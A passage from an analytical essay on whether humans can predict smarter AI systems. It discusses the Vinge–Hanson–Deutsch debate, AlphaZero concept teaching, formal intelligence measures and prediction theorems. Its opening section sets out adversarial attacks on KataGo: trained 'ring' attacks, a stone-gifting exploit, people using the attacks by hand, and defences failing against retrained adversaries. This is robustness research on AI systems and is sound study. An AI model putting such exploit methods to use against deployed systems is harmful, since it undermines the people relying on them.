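Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against this protected version. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and it beat the unprotected KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games. In those games KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans. Wang and colleagues also had KataGo search ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour a move on good home hardware. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games. In the games KataGo lost, its estimate of its chances was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

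The adversary is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. Its 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, and KataGo is far above any amateur, so by Elo the adversary should easily beat amateurs. No set of ratings can fit three players who beat each other in a circle, because the leads around the circle must add up to zero. KataGo's past results were a good guide only to games against opponents who played roughly like its earlier ones.

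People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Others have since used ring attacks by hand against four more Go programs. *Beyond the Board*, a post by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the people who can win this way as amateurs.

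In these positions, a weaker player correctly predicted KataGo's moves and the result of the game, and KataGo did not. So a weakness in a system makes it easier to predict for the few people who have found the weakness, while everyone else predicts the wrong result.

### Attempts to repair the program

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the ring adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only a little search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though the network used more search.

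Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on attack positions, which by then had gone on much longer. The second was nine rounds in which they trained the program against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved program. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly picks up local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. For each version, they then looked for an adversary that could beat it. The table gives the results at the same heavy amount of search, 65,536 positions per move.

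| Defence | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used some form of the ring attack. Another adversary found a new method, setting up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 positions per move. A spectator who had learned from Deep Blue to respect a strong program's surprising moves might have mistaken KataGo's loss of the stones for a deep sacrifice.

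The defences did help. One new adversary beat the program from the arms race in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but found no defence that held against an adversary later trained to get around it.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer explained why the weaknesses are so hard to fix. Rings seldom occur when KataGo plays itself, so it has few examples to learn from. Rings also vary enormously in their size, the space inside them and the condition of the stones around them, and what KataGo learns from ordinary fights between large groups of stones does not seem to carry over well enough to rings. The free gift of two stones has a different cause. It depends on a rule against repeating an earlier position. That rule almost never matters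 in practice, and the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule does.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tried a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer designs. It reduced their measure of the ring attack's success from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 recorded games, so it shows resistance to a known attack, which is easier to achieve than resistance to new ones.

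The most recent published tests of this kind appear to date from 2024, so it is unclear whether the 2026 version of KataGo has the same weakness. By 2024, KataGo had already become harder to attack by hand. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game from March 2024 in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 network, but KataGo was playing without search. According to the website, the method is difficult for people to learn and requires more precision as KataGo searches more.

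Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that other systems will be harder to protect, because Go has fixed rules and limits an attacker's choice of moves, and because programs play it far better than people do. Neither group tested this outside Go.

Someone who bets on KataGo against a professional will still nearly always win, provided the opponent has not searched for weaknesses in it. That is usually a safe assumption for a spectator, but not for a company whose system faces attackers with their own copy of it. A long record without successful attacks would not reassure the company much. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

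## The view that human understanding has no ceiling

Vinge's goldfish comparison suggests that people could study a superhuman mind indefinitely and never understand it. Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, disputed this in a comment of his own. He argued that a goldfish can't understand people because it seems unable to think abstractly at all, so nobody can explain anything to it, and not because it is so many steps below them. People can think abstractly, and Hanson thought that this ability, along with a good knowledge of minds in general, is most of what one mind needs to understand another in outline.

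The goldfish comparison also places all minds on a single scale, where none can understand minds far above its own level. Hanson thought the sciences of mind offered a richer picture. Animals have impressive special skills but can hardly abstract from their experience or tell others about it. The computer programs of 1998 had general abilities but few useful skills. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp line between systems that can express only a few kinds of claim and systems that can express a huge range. Humans probably crossed that line when they acquired language. Hanson wrote that even a very stupid program can understand almost anything if somebody explains it in enough detail.

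He admitted that the best account of future minds might need concepts that nobody has yet, but he saw no reason why people couldn't develop them or learn them from others. As an example, he cited how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in a few years of serious work. He also accepted that a single person can handle only so much complexity, but argued that humanity as a whole has no such limit because groups already understand things that none of their members do.

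The claim about groups is the most doubtful part. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, mentioned the Boeing 747, which supposedly no one person fully understands. Engineers can still build one because they can divide it into parts and check each part, and each joint between parts, separately. Extra people help much less with an idea that can't be divided, such as a joke, which a person has to hear in full to understand.

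### Vinge's partial retreat

Vinge answered each commenter. In earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, but this group objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He still favoured the strong version of the claim, though he had found views like Hanson's increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

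He also described a superhuman mind that people could more or less imagine. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part is probably small. A superhuman mind might have a self-aware part no deeper than a person's but base its decisions on a vastly larger unconscious. To us, it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. We might not follow its decisions very well, just as we might not follow those of a gifted doctor who can't explain how she reached a diagnosis.

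In *Singularity*, a post to the email list where the debate continued, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and he shifted the argument to timing. He said most thoughtful people would agree that superhuman machines may well exist within a billion years and that we would find their world very hard to envision. He took Vinge's radical claim to be that such machines would arrive within decades, and that the world would then change beyond our imagining in a few years.

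Nine days later, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is much weaker than the "opaque wall" of his 1993 essay, because people can predict a good deal about something they understand less well than they would like. But Vinge had not given up his earlier view. On 19 September he wrote that the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human.

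### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, went further than Hanson in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his argument at length. Deutsch was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond the understanding of human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

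Deutsch considers two things Rees could mean. The first is that our brains are too slow or have too little memory. Deutsch answers that people can use computers to make up for this, as they have used pencil and paper for centuries. A computer that can carry out a few basic operations can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch holds that brains are universal in this sense too. The second possible meaning is that we could never understand some things, whatever tools we had. Deutsch replies that this amounts to saying the world is not explicable, and that appealing to a realm only superhumans can explain is no better than appealing to the gods of Greek myth.

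Deutsch concludes that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained and limited only by speed, memory and what they know so far. He guesses that a true AI would also be a universal explainer, and therefore a person. It might be far ahead of us, but its ideas would be of a kind we could reach. Deutsch is more tentative here than his reply to Rees suggests. He says that other levels of universality are conceivable, and that he only assumes there are none.

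The argument about speed and memory is sound within limits, but "given enough time and memory" can mean more of both than anyone could ever have. One reader in the discussion imagines using an endless notebook to calculate A(5,5), a value of the Ackermann function, which has a few short rules. The much smaller value A(4,2) already has 19,729 digits. The digits of A(5,5) would not fit in the observable universe, so no one will ever write them out, even though anyone can learn the rules in an afternoon.

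The same reader's more important objection is that carrying out a calculation is different from understanding it. Another reader says he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic in kindergarten, but would have had no idea why he was doing it and could not have worked out a rule again if he had forgotten it. A person who follows a machine's reasoning line by line may be in the same position. One of Deutsch's defenders answers that Deutsch does not equate computing with explaining. That seems right, but it weakens Deutsch's case, because the ability of brains to compute anything computable then doesn't show that they can explain anything that can be explained.

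Deutsch's reply to the idea that humans can never understand some things has a different weakness. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, yet it is not supernatural. Deutsch would say that humans, unlike chimpanzees, are universal explainers, but that is what Rees doubted.

### Truths that a mind might never reach

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the opposing view its standard form in a 1989 paper on the mind–body problem. He called a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason to think that the series ends with us. His example was the link between the brain and consciousness. We know consciousness through introspection and the brain through the senses. Neither shows us both, and McGinn argued that neither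 can supply the concept that would connect them. He still thought the link was entirely natural and that a different kind of mind might understand it.

Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys can't understand the questions physicists ask about electrons, whereas people do understand the question McGinn says they can't answer. This is a real difference, but it doesn't rule out questions that we are unable to ask, and nobody could give an example of one. As a reader in the Deutsch discussion points out, if there is something people can't think of, the most they will notice is that they are confused. Past successes don't show that human understanding has no ceiling either, because they include only problems that people were able to solve.

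Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues against Deutsch on evolutionary grounds. Natural selection designed us to reproduce, and it would be surprising if the same brains could understand everything. This is a reason to expect limits somewhere, but it gives little indication of where they are, since natural selection didn't design us to play chess or do algebra either. The article also argues that even most physicists don't really understand quantum mechanics, and accept it because it predicts experimental results with extraordinary accuracy.

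If he is right about quantum mechanics, people can predict very well what they do not understand, which counts against Vinge as much as against Deutsch. McGinn's example also has little bearing on machines. People might never be able to understand the explanation of consciousness and could still predict what a chess program or a trading program will do. Cognitive closure could make machines unpredictable only if it affected something that a machine could use.

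*Strong uncontainability*, the Arbital encyclopedia entry that supplied the earlier example of the household and the air conditioner, asks whether any such useful field exists. The household needed only some lessons to understand the machine, but no number of lessons would let a chimpanzee understand it. All the historical examples of surprise are like the household's, in that people could understand what surprised them once it was taught. No one has yet presented an idea from a machine that experts studied for years and showed they could not understand.

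### Following, foreseeing and finding

Much of the dispute goes away once one separates three abilities: following an explanation eventually, predicting in time to act, and finding the explanation unaided. Hanson and Deutsch argue that people can eventually follow an explanation. Under Vinge's Principle, people cannot always foresee what a smarter system will do. The household could have followed an explanation of the air conditioner but could not have foreseen it. Arbital suggests more broadly that, for most practical problems, nobody in the tenth century could even have checked the best modern solution.

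People can fall behind a machine even if they can understand everything it does. Suppose a machine produces one important result a week, and a team of experts needs thirteen weeks to understand each one. After a year it has produced 52 results and the team has understood four. Thirteen teams could keep up, which fits Hanson's argument about groups. But if the machine's output doubled every year, then after ten years keeping up would take more than 13,000 teams. The teams might work faster if an AI explained the results to them, provided they could trust its explanations.

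Finding an idea is usually much harder than following it. Students learn calculus in a year or two, though mathematicians took centuries to develop it. So a person can understand a smarter system's work without being its equal, which is one reason to doubt that people can learn what machines can do only if they match them. But people can follow an idea only after someone or something has found it, and a forecast has to be made before then.

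One reader in the Deutsch discussion expects that he could come to understand anything if better hardware gradually became part of his brain. But this future self might be unable to go back and explain it to him as he is now. Vinge's friend, who planned to keep pace as intelligence increased, was counting on this kind of understanding, which would not help people who stayed as they were.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

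In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people can learn from a machine what no person knows. AlphaZero had learned chess only by playing against itself, so it might use ideas that no player has had. By studying its games, people had already picked up some of its strategies, such as pushing the pawns at the edge of the board. Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas that people would not think to look for.

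They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. Inside AlphaZero's neural network, each chess position produces a long list of numbers, and the researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among those numbers. For each concept they solved

min ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept,

where v is the direction and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of its entries. Making this sum small forces most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant detail. The method drew on AlphaZero's search as well as its network, because the researchers wanted concepts that explain a plan over several moves.

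They then applied two filters, which removed most of the candidate concepts. A concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human games. It also had to be teachable, meaning that another AI program with no prior knowledge of it could learn it and use it to do better at a task. The researchers turned the concepts that passed into chess puzzles. In one puzzle, most players would continue the attack on the king's side by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero instead makes a quiet queen move to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

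The researchers measured how often four of the world's top grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves, showed them its solutions to example positions, and then measured again. All four improved, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. AlphaZero often combined familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways or applied concepts in positions where doing so goes against human chess principles. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn from experience to associate certain ideas with certain positions, and that AlphaZero lacks these biases.

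Because the score measured agreement with AlphaZero, the grandmasters had become better at action prediction, at least in positions of these kinds, without becoming as strong as AlphaZero. This shows that people can close part of the gap by studying examples. The result is consistent with Vinge's Principle, which concerns exact prediction.

The evidence is thin. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of all four improving by luck. Some of the gain may also have come from getting used to the puzzles. Separating that from learning AlphaZero's ideas would require a comparison with players who practised without seeing its solutions. The researchers chose top grandmasters partly because they were likely to be close enough to AlphaZero in skill to learn from it, so an ordinary club player might have learned nothing.

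Even a much larger study of this design could not show that human understanding has no ceiling. The researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn, and their method would miss any concept that does not correspond to a single direction in the network. If AlphaZero has ideas that no person could follow, these are the steps most likely to have excluded them.

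## What "smarter" would have to mean

Few people would call AlphaZero smarter than a grandmaster without adding "at chess". Vinge, Yampolskiy and their critics use "smarter" in different senses, and only some of those senses imply that a smarter mind must be unpredictable.

### Faster thought

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind in his 1993 essay. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". His example was a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards, and so has about 2,700 years to think for every day that passes outside.

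The obstacle for the guards is the deadline, as it is for someone working through Deep Blue's calculations by hand. A plan that took him four hours of his own time would take only about fourteen milliseconds outside, but a guard who had a record of his thoughts would need about four hours to retrace it.

People could also estimate roughly what such a mind would achieve by asking what a capable person would do with centuries to think. Some work would still take as long as it does now. The technology writer Kevin Kelly points out that thinking cannot speed up a cell's metabolism, so a fast mind testing a drug would still have to wait for the results. Vinge did not expect speed alone to expand what a mind is capable of understanding. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living". He also wrote that a mind whose capacity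 never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. The prisoner would reach that age within days, and he might then be easier to predict than when he started.

### Better results at one task

A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, yet it is easy to predict. Anyone can see that 4,713 × 8,269 ends in 7 and comes to about 39 million, and can work out the other digits with a pencil. The calculator's advantage is that it is fast and doesn't make mistakes.

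Stockfish, by contrast, wins by choosing better moves than people do, and people can't work out the best move themselves however careful they are. So better results make a system's actions unpredictable only if those results come from better choices in a domain that people can't solve.

If "smarter" means better at a task, outcomes are easy to predict, because calling a system better at a task is already a prediction about its results. That prediction can fail when conditions change, as it did when KataGo played an opponent trained to exploit it.

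### Better results across all tasks

Being good at one thing is not what most people mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, noted that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if somebody changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. They wanted a measure that would apply to any machine, and they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

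Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The terms have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in view of everything the agent has done and observed so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The reward takes the place of a goal, as food does when psychologists test animals that cannot understand instructions.
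- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total can never exceed 1.
- E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much.

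Since E is infinite, the environments can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Almost everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

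An agent that acts at random scores about as low as any agent that isn't trying to fail. Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. Deep Blue scores lower than a much simpler program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. That program takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score.

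Under this measure, a more intelligent system is not necessarily harder to predict. The simple program scores higher than Deep Blue, yet anybody who kept the same table could predict its next action at least 90% of the time. No amateur could predict Deep Blue's moves nearly as well. Very intelligent agents would also be easy to predict in many simple environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can choose "up" or "down" and gets a reward only when it changes its choice. Any good agent will soon alternate between the two.

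Another example reverses the usual pattern, in which people can foresee the result but not the action. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. An intelligent player will have settled on yes by the thirteenth note. But when the player says yes to that note, the man pulls out a gun and shoots, which the player had no way of knowing would happen. An observer with the same information would correctly predict the player's answer but not the outcome.

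A high score is also little evidence that an agent can do any particular difficult task. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰, so an agent could fail there completely with no noticeable effect on its total score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes this criticism, noting that almost all environments are more complex than that, yet the simpler ones determine nearly the whole score.

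The ranking also depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Deep Blue would rank higher in a language with a single short instruction for "chess". Legg and Hutter knew that changing the language could reorder agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent ones as long as the language was simple. Hutter later concluded with Leike, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that intelligence measured this way is "entirely subjective".

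The measure may behave better than that in practice. Nobody can calculate K exactly, but testers can generate random programs, use them as environments and average an agent's results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a test of this kind, in which the agents expected to be more intelligent scored higher. Small changes to the programming language made no important difference, though the test used only one basic language.

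Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score on their measure of intelligence. They thought people would do well in extremely simple environments. But much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they wondered whether some learning programs might score about as well as people. If so, people may be able to predict programs that are as smart as they are by this measure.

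### Concepts the observer lacks

Vinge's other category, "strong superhumanity", is a mind qualitatively better than a human's. He admitted it was hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like. He thought many speculations about superintelligence pictured only a faster human, and that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about strong superhumanity instead.

A dog's owner has concepts that the dog lacks. The dog has no concept of employment, yet it knows when its owner usually comes home, and it can predict a walk when she picks up the lead. So an observer can predict a good deal from routine without having the concepts behind it. But the dog can't foresee that she will stay at home on Monday because it is a public holiday. The missing concept matters when it gives the owner a reason to do something new.

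A dog may expect food tonight, but it can't expect the bank to approve its owner's mortgage, because it can't form that thought. People might likewise be unable to conceive of some of the things a strongly superhuman mind would bring about. They could still forecast anything they can describe, such as whether the machine will keep running or whether people will have enough to eat.

No accepted test shows whether one mind has concepts that another could never acquire, and Deutsch would expect any such test to find none. Schut and colleagues found ideas in AlphaZero's games that were new to people, but the grandmasters seem to have learned them.

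### Choices the observer cannot improve on

Yudkowsky proposed a standard that depends on the observer. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you could systematically predict.

For beliefs, this means that you can't tell whether the agent's estimate will be too high or too low. A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not expect it to guess 10% too high. If you had a good reason to expect that, the superintelligence could find the same reason and correct its guess. Stock markets are roughly like this, since share prices are often wrong but hardly anyone can reliably say which way they will move over the next month.

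Efficiency of this kind makes an agent's answers easier to predict in one respect. Let X be the true number and A the agent's estimate. If you can't predict an error in either direction, then, given what you know,

E[A − X] = 0, and therefore E[A] = E[X],

where E is the average over the possibilities as you see them. Your best guess of the agent's answer is your own best guess of the truth. If you know little about stars, you may miss by a long way, though you will have no reason to expect a miss on one side. If you know the subject well, you can predict the answer closely.

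For choices, efficiency means that the agent does at least as well, by its own preferences, as it would with the best plan you can think of. Suppose someone predicts that a machine built to make paperclips will follow a certain plan, and you can think of a plan that would make more. The machine will not follow the first plan, unless you are wrong about how one of the two plans would turn out. You can't predict that it will follow your plan, because it may have found a better one, but you can expect it to make at least as many paperclips as your plan would.

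According to Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, an onlooker without a computer cannot detect exploitable habits, such as a fondness for moving pawns, in a chess program that is efficient relative to them. The only explanation they can give for a move is that it leads to a win. But a system can also be efficient in a domain much simpler than chess. A perfect tic-tac-toe player is efficient relative to everyone, and people can predict it.

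Few systems meet the standard. KataGo is efficient relative to most people who play it, but not relative to Pelrine, who knew of an error it would make repeatedly. Yudkowsky did not think the chess programs he knew were efficient relative to a grandmaster with hours to study the position, because some of their odd-looking moves really were mistakes. Companies are not efficient either, however many clever people they employ. A company's share price often rises when it abandons a policy that investors had recognised for years as a mistake. Testers can prove that a system is not efficient by finding one error they can predict, but if they find none, they may not have looked hard enough.

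One reader of the entry objected that efficiency roughly means being smarter in every way, whereas most arguments about superintelligence concern systems that are smarter in some ways. The reader saw no sudden change in danger or economic value when a system goes from one to the other. The reply was that efficiency is very plausible once a system has enough cognitive power. That may be true of a distant future system, but it doesn't help predict a system that is very good at one job and careless at another.

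Another reader offered a proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. The reader argued that it would correct any bias it knew about, and that by definition it would predict its own errors better than people could, so people could never know of a bias it had missed. The second step assumes almost everything the proof is meant to establish, because it defines a superintelligence as a system whose errors are hard for people to predict.

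### Winning at prediction itself

In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard describes a game between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins if the digits match, and otherwise the evader wins. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) develops a measure of intelligence that Hibbard based on this game. Roughly, a predictor is more intelligent if it can learn to predict evaders that use more computing time.

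Hibbard, building on a theorem of Legg's about predictors, showed that computing resources can determine who wins a game between a predictor and an evader. For any limit on computing time, some predictor can learn to predict every evader that stays within the limit, and some evader can learn to escape every predictor that does. Whichever side has enough computing resources to model the other accurately wins from then on. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) also ran the game as an experiment. Each program recorded its opponent's behaviour in a table. The tables started at the same length, and a program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Under a wide range of settings, one program eventually had all the resources and the other never recovered.

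The contest became stable when the programs made more of their choices at random. A program that tosses a fair coin for every choice wins half its games on average, no matter how powerful its opponent is. So a system can be impossible to predict without being intelligent.

The game need not have a best player either. In *The IMP game*, Brand and Dowe (2016) studied a version for programs that always finish their calculation. Suppose a predictor has a list of 1,000 programs, one of which the evader is running. The predictor assumes that the evader is running the first program until a prediction is wrong, then assumes the second, and so on. After at most 999 mistakes, it predicts every remaining digit correctly. An evader whose list includes the predictor can use the same method to work out each prediction and choose the opposite digit. Brand and Dowe proved that neither side has a strategy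 that is safe against everything the other might do. A crude program can therefore beat a sophisticated one if its author knew which opponent to expect.

One could use this kind of contest to define "smarter", so that a mind is smarter than you if it can predict you and you can't predict it. Vinge's Principle, that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, would then be true by definition. But people would have to test whether they could predict a machine before they could call it smarter in this sense, so the principle would add nothing to what the test had already shown.

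The principle is informative only if people measure intelligence by something other than predictability, such as games won or the range of tasks a system can do. They can then ask whether systems that score higher are harder to predict. The calculator and the table-keeping program show that higher-scoring systems needn't be.

### Whether one mind can be smarter overall

Kelly wrote in 2017 that intelligence "is not a single dimension" and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Calculators and search engines already exceed people in some respects, and Kelly expected future machines to be different from people more than superior to them.

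If he is right, one mind will seldom be ahead of another in everything. If two minds are equally likely to lead on each of ten independent abilities, the chance that one of them leads on all ten is only 1 in 512. Human abilities are not independent, however. Legg and Hutter note that standard intelligence tests, properly applied, all measure approximately the same thing. There is less reason to expect the abilities of machines to be correlated in this way.

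"Smarter" still has a clear meaning when one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, even if it applies to few pairs. The first agent then gets at least as high a total in Legg and Hutter's sum, whatever language supplies the weights. Kelly doubts that any machine could do at least as well as people in every environment, because engineers always face trade-offs and a specialist will beat a generalist. But trade-offs apply to designs with the same resources, and a machine with far more resources could still be better than people at everything. A program can also call on specialists. If it can pass chess positions to Stockfish and sums to a calculator, it plays chess and calculates as well as they do.

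Vinge's Principle survives Kelly's objection because it can apply to one domain at a time. The objection is a bigger problem for the broader claim that only an equal can predict a mind, since two minds with different strengths may not be equal or unequal in any overall sense. Forecasters can often avoid comparing programs with people. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* separates abilities defined by comparison with people from those that can be defined without mentioning people. The second group includes a program's understanding that it runs on a computer and that somebody could switch the computer off. A forecaster can ask when programs will understand this without deciding whether they will be smarter than anyone.

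A system can be better than people at prediction without being better at other things. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to read passages from web pages and guess each next token, the word or piece of a word that a language model handles as a unit. People saw the correct token after each guess. They averaged 29% correct, while OpenAI's GPT-3 got 56%. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model, beat every one of them. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

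The comparison was somewhat unfair to people, who were not used to dividing text into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably. In a second experiment, 54 people saw two candidate tokens and gave the probability that each was the real one. They again did worse than small models, though this may be partly because people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities.

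GPT-2, a model from the same period, also predicted text better than people did, yet people wrote more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Some knowledge that helps with prediction, such as how common a rare name is, hardly affects whether a text makes sense.

The people in the experiment were presumably about as intelligent as those who had written the web pages, but a small program predicted the writers' text better than the people did. So the best predictor of a mind is not always another mind of equal intelligence. Yampolskiy's proof assumes that whoever can predict decisions can also make them. That may hold for perfect prediction, but a model that is right about half the time can beat every human predictor and still write badly.

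The table shows what people could still predict about a system that was smarter than they are in each sense.

| Meaning of "smarter" | How to measure it | Are its actions predictable? | Are its outcomes predictable? | Is its level of ability predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks faster | Time taken on tasks that people can also do | Not in time to act, but people can retrace them later | Roughly what people would achieve with longer to think | Roughly, as human ability with more time |
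| Gets better results at one task | Ratings such as Elo, or test scores | Only where people can work out the best choice | Yes, under familiar conditions | Yes, for that task |
| Gets better results across all tasks | Legg and Hutter's score, estimated from random environments | Often, in simple environments | In most simple environments, but not for a given complex task | Only relative to a chosen programming language |
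| Has concepts the observer lacks | No accepted test | Only routine ones | Only those the observer can describe | A minimum, from what it has already done |
| Makes choices the observer cannot improve on | A search for predictable errors, which can disprove it but not prove it | The observer can rule out plans that are worse than their own | At least as good as the observer's best plan would achieve | A minimum, set by the observer's own ability |
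| Wins at prediction | Rounds won in a game like Hibbard's | No, by definition | Yes, within the game | Not outside the game |

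## What mathematics proves about predicting another system

Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence depends on its definition of "smarter". Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list it among more than forty results, mark it as not rigorous and query what "superhuman" means. Several other theorems about prediction avoid this difficulty because they are about programs, strings of digits and players of simple games, and their proofs do not use a definition of intelligence.

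### A sequence for every predictor

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) studied programs that try to predict each digit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits before it. He considered only sequences that some program can produce. To make the task easier, he allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor made only a finite number of mistakes.

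Even so, for every predictor there is a sequence on which it is wrong every time. To construct the sequence, run the predictor, look at its guess, write down the other digit, and repeat. If p(x₁…xₙ) is the guess after n digits, the next digit is

xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁…xₙ).

Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at first and then always repeats the last digit it saw, while each digit of the sequence is the opposite of its guess. The first digit is 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, and then it guesses 0, so the next digit is 1. The sequence is 101010…, a simple alternating pattern, yet the predictor gets every digit wrong.

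A predictor that starts with 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last digit would learn 101010… after one mistake. But it is always wrong on 111111…, which the repeating predictor learns easily because it guesses the last digit again. A combined predictor could follow whichever of the two has made fewer mistakes so far, and the repeating one when they are tied. It would learn both sequences but always be wrong on 100110011…, which is also a simple pattern.

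The program that writes the defeating sequence consists of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess, so it is hardly longer than the predictor and no cleverer. It needs a copy of the predictor and enough time to run it, much like the evader in Hibbard's game.

Predictors that give probabilities do little better. The program can always write the digit that the predictor considers less likely. For example, if the predictor gives 1 a 70% chance, the program writes 0. The predictor therefore does no better than someone tossing a coin. Legg credits the statistician A. P. Dawid with pointing out that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences.

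### How complex a predictor has to be

Legg measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, the same measure he and Hutter used for environments. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times, writes down the results as digits and repeats the whole string for ever. The shortest program for this sequence is usually about a million bits long, because it has to contain the digits. But a short program that looks for repeating patterns would learn the sequence soon after the digits began to repeat.

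No simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, however. Suppose a predictor p learns all sequences of complexity n or less. Some sequence defeats p, and since p learns everything up to n, that sequence must have a complexity above n. But the defeating sequence is at most slightly more complex than p itself, say by c bits. So

K(p) > n − c,

where K(p) is the complexity of the predictor and c is the same for every predictor. Legg also showed that a predictor of about this size is enough. For n = 1,000, his construction takes about 1,021 bits plus a fixed overhead.

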